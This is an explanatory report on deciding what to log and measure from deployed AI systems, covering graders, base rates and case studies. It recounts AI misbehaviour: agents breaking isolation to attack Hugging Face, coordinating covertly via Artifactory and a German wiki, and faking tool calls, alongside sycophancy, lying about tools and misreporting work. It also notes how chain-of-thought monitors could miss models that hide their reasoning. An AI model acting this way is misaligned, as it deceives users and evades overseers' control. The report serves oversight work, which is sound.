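# Choosing what to log from deployed AI systems before the important failures are known

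## What can be recorded from a deployed model, and why the choice comes early

Monitoring a deployed AI system means collecting data about it while people use it and examining that data for signs of trouble. Telemetry is the data a system sends back automatically. Websites and phone apps have produced it for decades, mostly about speed, crashes and load. Language models are harder to monitor because a model can reply promptly, return no error and still give a misleading answer.

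Tests run before a model's release cover only part of what happens afterwards. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives two reasons: tests mostly run in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use, and a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions.

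OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access, the model misbehaved in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, added safeguards and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and credited the monitoring with letting it find the problems. That monitoring had to be in place before anyone knew what it would catch.

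### One coding session and the records it can leave

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code on a user's computer. For example, a programmer types that the date parser fails on leap years and asks the agent for a fix. The agent writes out some reasoning, opens two files, runs the tests, looks up a library's documentation on the web, asks permission to edit a file, makes the edit, runs the tests again and reports that the bug is gone. The programmer clicks a thumbs-up four minutes after making the request.

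Nearly every step can leave a record. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows how detailed these records can be. It lists the fields that an organisation using the agent can export to its own monitoring system. This export is separate from Anthropic's own operational telemetry. The table compares the exported fields with the signals from the leap-year session.

| Signal | What the session could leave | What Claude Code exports |
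|---|---|---|
| Counters | Response times, errors, cost, lines changed, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) | Yes, once the organisation turns export on |
| User feedback | The thumbs-up, the approval of the edit | Survey answers, and accept or reject for each edit |
| Prompt and answer text | The request and the closing report | Length by default; text is optional |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning before each action | No |
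| Tool calls and results | Files opened, commands, test output, the web page | Tool name, success, duration and size by default; arguments and some output are optional |
| Network records | Addresses the computer contacted, and when | Only the status of connections to external tool servers |
| Metadata | Time, model version, settings, product, session identifier | Yes |
| Activations | The numbers inside the model as it processed each token | No |

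Metadata, meaning facts about a session other than its content, lets an analyst connect the other records. Claude Code gives every event that follows from one user prompt the same identifier, so an analyst can match the request with the commands and results. This matters most for long runs. OpenAI found that each step of a run can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. To see that sequence, an analyst has to be able to put the steps back in order.

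Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Suppose the agent had deleted the failing test instead of fixing the leap-year bug. The edit would show the deletion, and the reasoning might show whether the agent judged the test to be wrong or was only trying to make the tests pass. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

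The size of that advantage varies. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used public chat logs to forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in real use. For misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about a tool, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.5 on average when the program judging the answers could read the chain of thought, and by 3.1 when it could not. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. They expect the benefit to vary with the kind of misbehaviour, and they warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent.

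An agent interacts with the world through tool calls and their results, so exactly what a log includes about them can matter a good deal. Claude Code's optional record of tool output covers only certain tools, cuts long items short and contains nothing from a call that ends in an error, although another option keeps the error message. Failed calls deserve attention because, as Williams and colleagues note, unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour.

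If a script that the agent runs contacts a server without printing anything about it, the tool result shows nothing unusual. Evidence of the connection then has to come from network records kept outside the agent, by the sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent runs), a firewall or a proxy server.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it turns input into output. Rao and colleagues cite a growing consensus that rigorous evaluation needs access to such internals, and they list poor visibility into them as a gap in current monitoring. Developers have less reason to store activations than the table might suggest, because they can recompute them closely by feeding the text back through the model, provided they have kept the model's weights and the complete text, including the chain of thought.

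No single party holds all of these records. The company that trained the model sees what reaches its servers, the programmer's employer sees what it chose to export, and the programmer's computer holds a transcript that Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default. Rao and colleagues list this split as one of the obstacles to monitoring.

### Metrics, transcripts and samples

A metric is a number defined in advance and computed continuously, such as the share of requests that end in an error. A transcript is the full stored record of one conversation or agent run, including tool calls and their results. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, has one field for the score an evaluator gives a response and another for the whole chat history the model received. A grader is a model or program that reads a transcript and labels it for one defined behaviour. The share of transcripts with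 that label is then a metric.

A small example shows what goes missing on the way from transcript to metric. Williams and colleagues describe a behaviour called calculator hacking, which appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1: the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Imagine that a user asks what a rent of £1,240 comes to after a rise of 3.9%. The model enters "1240 × 1.039" in the browser tool and presents £1,288.36 as something it looked up. Another user asks when a museum opens, and the model really does search. In the transcripts the difference is plain. Now keep only the metrics:

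| | Browser calls | Errors | Seconds | Words in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent question | 1 | 0 | 6 | 40 |
| Museum question | 1 | 0 | 6 | 40 |

Very different transcripts can produce the same metric value, so no later analysis can separate these rows or recover the transcripts behind them. A developer who keeps the transcripts can still use them to compute a metric they think of next year.

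Claude Code's export loses information in the same way. When the software approves or blocks a command without asking the user, it logs the source of the decision as "config". That label covers the project's settings, the user's personal rules, company policy and several other possibilities. An investigator therefore can't tell from the event alone whose rule let a harmful command through.

Sampling transcripts is a compromise in which the developer stores some sessions whole and discards the rest, often because full agent transcripts take up a lot of space. Unlike a metric, which can cover all traffic but measures only one thing, a sample lets the developer investigate almost any question about behavior common enough to appear in it. With GPT-5.4, a later model, calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns of real use, or about one in 2,800. A random sample of 1,000 turns would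 have roughly a 70% chance of containing no cases.

### Why a missing record rarely comes back

A developer decides what to log before release, but a failure happens after release, and the developer may not recognise it until months later. The developer then needs to know when the failure began, which users it affected, and what the model had seen just before it, and can find this out only from records that already exist.

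Running the same request again is an unreliable way to recover what wasn't logged. A language model normally picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so a second run can produce different text. The output can vary even with the "temperature" set to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding.

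To repeat a model's answer exactly, an investigator would need to know how busy the server was when it produced the answer. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and that order can change the total because computers round after each addition. For example, a computer returns 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, after which the repeated answer diverges from the original.

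Engineers can remove this source of variation by switching off the flexible batching or by rewriting the low-level code so that batch size no longer matters. Gond, Kamath and colleagues report in *LLM-42* that the first method severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle and the second adds a fixed overhead. The larger obstacle, which would remain even if the model were perfectly repeatable, is that an agent's behaviour depends on things outside it. Since the leap-year session, the programmer has changed the code, the documentation page has moved and the server that timed out is working again.

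Williams and colleagues tried to get around this by having a second language model simulate the tools. They gave this simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time when the simulator had these resources and 11.6% when it didn't; chance would be 50%. This is a strong result for forecasting how a new model will behave, but the method is much less useful for finding out what an old one did, because a plausible tool result may not be the one the agent received. The method also depended on good records, and the researchers drew their runs from traffic for which they had the full state of the code.

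OpenAI ran into the same limit on a smaller scale. It replayed situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, but cautioned that the replays would not necessarily reproduce the misaligned action every time, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environment.

Developers can sometimes make up for data they failed to log. If a behaviour is frequent, a developer can start logging it today and have examples by next week, though these won't show when it began or whom it affected earlier. Version-control systems and other companies' servers sometimes hold a copy of what the agent did. Developers can't rely on either, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues for planning instead. It identifies activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools as the material that helps to explain an incident, and sets out what developers and deployers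 should retain for investigators.

### Known, unmeasured and novel failures

What a developer needs from its records depends on how much it already understands about a failure.

A known failure with a metric is one that someone has described and built a grader or counter for. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of such failures in GPT-5.4, including deceiving the user about tool use. What remains unknown is how often the behaviour occurs and whether the rate is rising, and the metric measures both directly if the grader is accurate. A modest store of transcripts is enough to check the grader.

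A known failure without a metric is one that the developer could describe but does not count, perhaps because nobody has written a grader or because the behaviour is hard to define precisely. For example, OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs. A company might know of such a weakness without knowing how often it spoils real work. If the company has kept transcripts, a grader written this month can measure last month's traffic, but if it hasn't, it can only count failures from when it starts recording.

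A novel failure type is a kind of misbehaviour that no existing metric or grader was defined to catch and that nobody at the developer has yet described. Calculator hacking was one until someone noticed and named it. The developer cannot say in advance which field it will need for such a failure. A metric kept for another purpose may happen to reveal the new behaviour, but the rent example shows how easily such behaviour can leave every metric looking normal.

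Developers have two broad strategies for coping with this. One is to define metrics in advance. Metrics cost little to store, cover all traffic, expose little of what users wrote and can raise an alarm within minutes, but they are limited to questions somebody thought to ask beforehand. The other is to keep broad records and search them later. This lets developers investigate questions they hadn't anticipated, but it costs more, accumulates personal data and is no use until someone searches the records.

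Most developers mix the two. Williams and colleagues ran fixed graders for their 20 categories and also ran an automated audit that looked for misbehaviour outside the list. There is no standard for how much of each to use. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report said that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and many organisations will accept whatever their software logs when they switch it on. Claude Code then logs numbers and metadata but not text. An organisation that recognised a new failure in March would have the lengths of January's prompts but not their wording, and the default settings would already have deleted the transcripts on its programmers' own computers.

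## Metrics defined before release: how they work and what they miss

### From a named behaviour to an alert

A metric for misbehaviour starts with a written definition. Williams and colleagues, for example, define "lying about tools" as misstating what a tool returned or inventing tool results. The coding agent in the leap-year session would meet that definition if it reported that all the tests passed when two had failed, but not if it skipped the tests and said so.

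Some behaviours are harder to define precisely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in mental health conversations and had outside experts review them. Clinicians who judged individual replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so no grader can match all of them.

The developer then turns the definition into a grader. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5 Thinking one prompt per behaviour and had it label only the last reply in each conversation. Before trusting such labels, a developer tests the grader on conversations that already have reliable labels. The test measures recall, the share of real cases that the grader finds, and precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 84% recall and 81% precision on an internal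 test set for a grader that looked for deception in the model's chain of thought. Precision drops when a behaviour is rarer in real traffic than in the test set, so a developer can't assume that 81% of flags in real use will be correct.

Next, the developer runs the grader on a sample of real traffic. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues graded about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from two weeks in March 2026. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they left out temporary chats, enterprise customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Their figures therefore would not have shown an increase in lying about tools inside Codex.

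The developer divides the number of flagged turns by the number of graded turns to get a rate, then compares it with a baseline, usually the previous model's rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes using estimated rates mainly to check that the new model had not become worse. If the rate in a serious category had worsened greatly, OpenAI would have investigated further before release.

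An alert goes off when the same comparison crosses a threshold. Suppose a grader checks 100,000 turns a day and normally flags about 10. The count varies by chance, so the developer sets the alert at 20. Chance alone will then trigger it on about one day in 290. With twenty such metrics, the developer would get a false alert roughly every two weeks. If the behaviour becomes twice as common, the alert will go off on slightly more than half of days, so the developer will usually know within two days. Real counts vary more than this calculation assumes, because misbehaviour comes in clusters. For example, one broken tool can affect thousands of conversations in an afternoon.

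### How a small error rate swamps a rare behaviour

The alert works only if most of the flags are real. For example, a behaviour might occur 10 times per 100,000 turns, and a grader might catch 90% of real cases but also wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless turns.

| | Turns | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 10 | 9 |
| Behaviour absent | 99,990 | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 109 |

The metric shows 109 cases per 100,000 turns, almost eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of the flagged cases are real. If the behaviour doubles, the count rises from 109 to 118. A count of that size commonly moves by 10 from one day to the next by chance, so the developer would probably not notice the increase.

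Developers need to measure behaviours this rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It compares detecting them to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The same grader's flags would be right more often for more common behaviours. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) calculates that at 100 cases per 100,000, about half of its flags would be wrong. But many graders make far more errors. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of language models that check citations, estimates that if 2% of the entries in reference lists were bad, about 24 of every 25 entries that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms.

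A standard formula corrects a measured rate for the grader's errors:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Here the correction gives (109 − 100) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), which is 10 per 100,000, the right answer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* notes that the correction is exact when the error rates are known. In practice a developer has to estimate them, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes doing so from a set of answers that people have also labelled.

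For rare behaviours, the estimate of the false-positive rate has to be very precise. If the rate in the example were 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the formula would give 21 cases per 100,000, and at 0.11% it would give a negative number. People would have to label about 400,000 harmless turns to estimate the rate to within 0.01 percentage points.

It takes much less work to have people read the 109 flagged turns and discard the 100 mistakes. Reviews like this can change a result substantially. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to look for signs of substance misuse in British police logs. The model found them in 12.8% of incidents, but using human review to adjust for its errors lowered the estimate to 5.0%.

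Reading the conversations a grader flagged doesn't reveal the cases it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines graders of agents that handle customers' transactions and warns that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate. To find out how much a grader misses, people also have to read some of the conversations it passed as harmless.

Comparisons between model versions can still be valid with a poor grader, as long as it makes the same errors on both. But a new model may write differently. If its style raised the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.12%, the grader would flag about 20 more turns per 100,000, more than twice the 9 that a real doubling of the behaviour would add.

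### What OpenAI's 20 categories show

Williams and colleagues give the most detailed public example of metrics defined before release. Eleven of their 20 categories cover harmful content, such as hate, graphic violence and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine cover misaligned behaviour, mostly forms of deception, and signs that the model believes it is being tested. The table shows rates for half of the categories, in cases per 100,000 turns.

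| Category | What the grader looks for | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | States something as true after indicating in its chain of thought that it isn't | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Claims to have finished a task or answered a question when it hasn't | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 |
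| Lying about tools | Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | Produces sexual content that OpenAI forbids | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | Abuses or threatens a person or group | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | Encourages harmful dependence on the model | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Confirmation hacking | Asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 |
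| Self-harm | Gives unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Evaluation awareness | Writes in its chain of thought that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.2 |

These figures come from graders, which Williams and colleagues caution may be imperfect. The table does limit how high the false-positive rates can be. The self-harm grader flagged only 3.7 turns per 100,000 in total, so its false-positive rate can't be higher than 0.0037%, far lower than in the worked example, though it could still be missing many real cases. The limit is much looser for fabricated facts, where a false-positive rate of 0.1% would account for almost a third of the flags.

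The apparent drop of about a quarter in self-harm between the two models may be due to chance. In a sample of 700,000, a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 means about 26 cases. With so few cases, the true rate of flags could easily be anywhere from 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000, and GPT-5.2's rate falls inside that range.

Fabricated facts rose by a fifth, and with more than 2,000 cases, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the rise doesn't establish that GPT-5.4 is worse. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for the earlier models and found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI had changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments while the models were in use. Users and their requests also change, for example when a school term starts.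 Any of these changes could raise the rate by a fifth.

Larger changes are easier to interpret because, in the categories that changed most, the differences between models exceeded the variation within one deployment. The rate of lying about tools, for example, more than tripled with GPT-5.4. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer stored conversations from GPT-5.2's users, they predicted a rate of 198, close to the 207 they later found in real use. The users' requests were the same in that test, so most of the increase probably came from the new model.

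Ordinary mistakes can also make metrics misleading. Williams and colleagues originally mistranscribed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which would have made GPT-5.4's rate look like a fourfold increase over GPT-5.2's.

When a developer improves a grader, the new version's results are no longer comparable with the old ones. Unless the developer has kept the old conversations and can grade them again, it has to choose between a better metric and results it can compare over time.

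### What fixed metrics do well

Despite these problems, metrics are fast and compact. A day's results for 20 categories fit into 21 numbers (one count per category, plus the number of turns graded). The developer can delete the conversations once the grader has read them.

Choosing the metrics in advance also limits how many patterns an analyst can find by accident. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a check from Microsoft called an A/A test, in which engineers split users at random into two groups and give both the same product. At the usual 95% confidence level, about 5% of such comparisons will still show a "significant" difference. With 20 metrics, that is one false finding on average. An analyst who goes through 2,000 combinations of country, language, topic and time of day should expect about 100 false findings.

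Kohavi and colleagues recommend running A/A tests continuously. A developer could do the same for its safety metrics by splitting one model's traffic in two at random and comparing the metrics between the halves. If the halves regularly differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the sampling or the grading.

Fixing the analysis beforehand also makes disappointing results harder to explain away. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their categories, measurement period and statistical tests before they looked at GPT-5.4's real-world rates. They had predicted that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The forecasts did better in 11 of the 20 categories but failed the registered test, and the researchers reported that the evidence did not support their prediction.

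### No metric for the behaviour: GPT-4o in April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

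The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on prepared sets of prompts, and the results of these offline evaluations generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model while others kept the old one. The users with the new model seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

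OpenAI released the update because its metrics were favourable, despite testers' vague unease. By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout ended, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later said the release was "the wrong call". In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned an optional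 early-testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

Sycophancy was already a known type of failure, but OpenAI had no metric for it. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The episode is therefore good evidence that a developer should measure the problems it already knows about, but weaker evidence about failures that nobody has imagined.

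OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings in the A/B test to judge the result. If people tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better on such a test. More users or a longer test would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected that bias.

### A worse product with better numbers: the Bing bug

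Microsoft's search engine, Bing, provides a clearer example of a metric that improved for the wrong reason. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a bug made Bing show some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%.

Both increases happened because the search results were bad. People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, which raised the number of queries. The advertisements also looked more useful next to bad results, so people clicked on them more often. Bing's executives had made its share of all searches and its revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, and the bug looked like a large improvement on short-term measures of this kind.

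The researchers traced the problem by splitting the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an experiment, the design fixes the number of users in each group, so only sessions per user and queries per session can change. An increase in sessions per user is good, because satisfied people come back. More queries per session is usually bad, because it means that people need more attempts to find something.

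Suppose a person visits Bing ten times a month and makes two searches per visit, for a total of 20. If the results get worse and the person needs 2.2 searches per visit, the total rises to 22. If the person later gets tired of Bing and visits only eight times a month, the total drops to 17.6. A short experiment would end before the drop and record only the increase.

Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key measure in Bing's experiments. They were more cautious about queries per session, since a fall might mean that people found their answer faster or that they gave up. *A Dirty Dozen*, a later paper based on thousands of Microsoft experiments, reports that teams repeatedly drew wrong conclusions from changes in their metrics and warns that good metrics are not enough.

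Similarly, a chatbot that misunderstands people will receive more follow-up messages, which a dashboard may show as growing engagement. Safety metrics can mislead in a different way. The grader for fabricated facts checks whether the chain of thought indicates that a statement is untrue. If a future model stopped revealing this in its reasoning, the measured rate would fall even if the model misled people just as often. Likewise, the drop in evaluation awareness from 10.3 to 2.2 could mean either that GPT-5.4 suspects a test less often or that it writes down its suspicions less often.

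A developer can guard against this by pairing metrics that should move together. If the number of messages per conversation rises, the share of users who return the following week should not fall. If the chain of thought indicates that the model is fabricating fewer facts, independent fact-checks of the answers should also find fewer errors. When paired metrics don't move together as expected, someone needs to read transcripts.

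### Turning a missed failure into a metric

Developers can respond to each of these failures by adding a metric for it, as OpenAI did with sycophancy. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. It reported that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on its offline test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real users, the rate of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

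The same happened with other problems. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. Calculator hacking also became one of the 20 categories.

Metrics defined before release are effective at catching known failures when they recur. If OpenAI had tracked a sycophancy metric in April 2025, it might have stopped the GPT-4o update before release, or at least had a measurement to consider alongside the testers' concerns. Now that the metric exists, OpenAI can compare each new model with the last one and notice if the problem returns without waiting for users to complain.

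Training on the metric makes it less trustworthy, however. A model rewarded for a low sycophancy score may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid phrases the grader recognises. The fall in sycophancy scores in real traffic is encouraging because it covers a random sample of ordinary replies, not just test prompts. The evidence would be stronger if people who had no part in designing the grader had judged the replies and found a similar improvement.

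The sycophancy metric also can't show whether GPT-4o had been becoming more sycophantic for months before the April update, unless OpenAI still has the transcripts. And it didn't help with calculator hacking, which appeared in November 2025, three months after OpenAI reported its sycophancy results.

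## Failures that came to light through signals nobody had planned

Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the main warning was that some testers felt the model was slightly off. Four other failures in 2025 and 2026 came to light through signals that nobody had set up to catch them, including a service outage, a spam clean-up and users' complaints. In each case, somebody noticed something was wrong well before anyone could explain it.

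### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they used Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, as a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to May 12, during an earlier training run.

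OpenAI received at least five signs of trouble:

| Date | Signal | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not learn of the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool detected a port sweep, a systematic check for open network connections | Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised against stopping the run |
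| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity took Artifactory down, and an alert followed | Staff found signs of a break-in, rebuilt Artifactory and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related calls, which concern accounts and permissions | Staff stopped the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

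Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* drew attention to the June 27 alert. OpenAI's technical report on the incident confirms the alert in the main text but leaves it out of the table of key events. The responders that day recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, two weeks before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Two groups inside the company had seen the message board by the time of the July outage, but OpenAI says that the leaders of the response to the outage were not aware of it.

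The July 19 alert came from ordinary security monitoring, which companies use mainly to catch human intruders. OpenAI had planned the alert, but not for this kind of failure.

Hugging Face had itself detected the attack and, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* notes, disclosed it without knowing who was responsible. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation and had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The companies could link their investigations because both had kept these details.

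OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chain of thought in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly in their chain of thought about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident in detail, so it is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch failures nobody has described yet. An alert also isn't enough if responders underestimate the problem, as they did with the June 27 alert.

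Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They mainly used a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, and about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the chain of thought. They traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts and estimated that they had records of slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

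The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. Most transcripts were also missing small pieces, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset during the tests. Agents had faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts. These were small, obvious trials, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler fakes. A developer that relies on transcripts to explain what an agent did therefore also needs records that the agent can't alter.

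OpenAI traced the agents' files in Artifactory back to April 20. It could probably do this because staff had kept a copy of the damaged system's storage before they rebuilt it in July. The rebuild cleared the message board, so much of the board's early history might have been lost without that copy.

### The German wiki

In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents filled DSEWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, with answers and tips for tasks they were working on. According to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the agents started posting there on May 24. On June 2 a volunteer moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up as spam. In the week from June 16, the agents made about 13,000 edits.

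ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Even the simplest edit counter would have detected the increase from an average of two edits a year to almost 1,900 a day, but it would not have explained it. The moderator noticed the posts after only nine days, but spam was the obvious explanation because wikis attract a lot of it and the Hugging Face incident had not yet happened.

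After that incident became public, outside researchers began looking for traces of AI agents on the open web. They asked Kimi K3, a language model from China, to list kinds of software where agents might be able to post, and its list included early wikis. They then used a script to explore each kind. The researchers published their findings on September 4, 103 days after the first posts on DSEWiki.

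OpenAI may have known much earlier. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers took this as evidence that employees had found out and shut the agents down. Reuters' sources, whom Willison quotes, said OpenAI officials had known for weeks before the findings came out. OpenAI confirmed the incident but did not say when it learned of it, so outsiders can't tell whether its monitors caught the agents.

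The public evidence came mainly from the wiki, which recorded the text of the posts, the account names and the network addresses. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. That alone would be weak evidence, since anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher". About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. The researchers could read the agents' messages to one another but not their instructions or most of their reasoning, which only the company running the agents could have stored.

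### Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025

In August and September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), one bug sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes removed the most probable next token from the model's choices.

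Users noticed the routing bug before Anthropic's tests detected it. The bug began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model. On August 29 Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers. Many more requests then went to the wrong servers, and complaints jumped the same day. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic did not immediately connect the complaints with the change because it had no clear way to match online reports to recent changes in its systems.

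The complaints were also contradictory because each bug had different symptoms and affected different models and hardware. When the routing bug sent a request to the wrong server, it usually sent the follow-up messages there too, so one programmer could repeatedly get poor responses while a colleague saw nothing wrong. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server.

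Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and could still complete the test tasks. Averages can also hide problems that affect few requests. If misrouted requests succeeded 10 percentage points less often than others, the overall success rate would fall by only 0.08 points with 0.8% of requests affected, and by 1.6 points with 16% affected. On a test with 10,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a success rate of 80% by about 0.4 points, which would obscure the smaller drop. An evaluation can detect a routing error only if its questions go through the same routing system as users' requests. Anthropic said it would now run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

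Better planned tests might have caught some of this. InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of code). He thought Anthropic's published test for the third bug only demonstrated the fault and could not serve as a routine check.

Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that these controls limit when engineers can look at users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Engineers often couldn't see the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. Complaints on social media could alert Anthropic to a problem, but conversations submitted as feedback were much more useful for finding the cause. Anthropic did not estimate how many days the controls added to the diagnosis.

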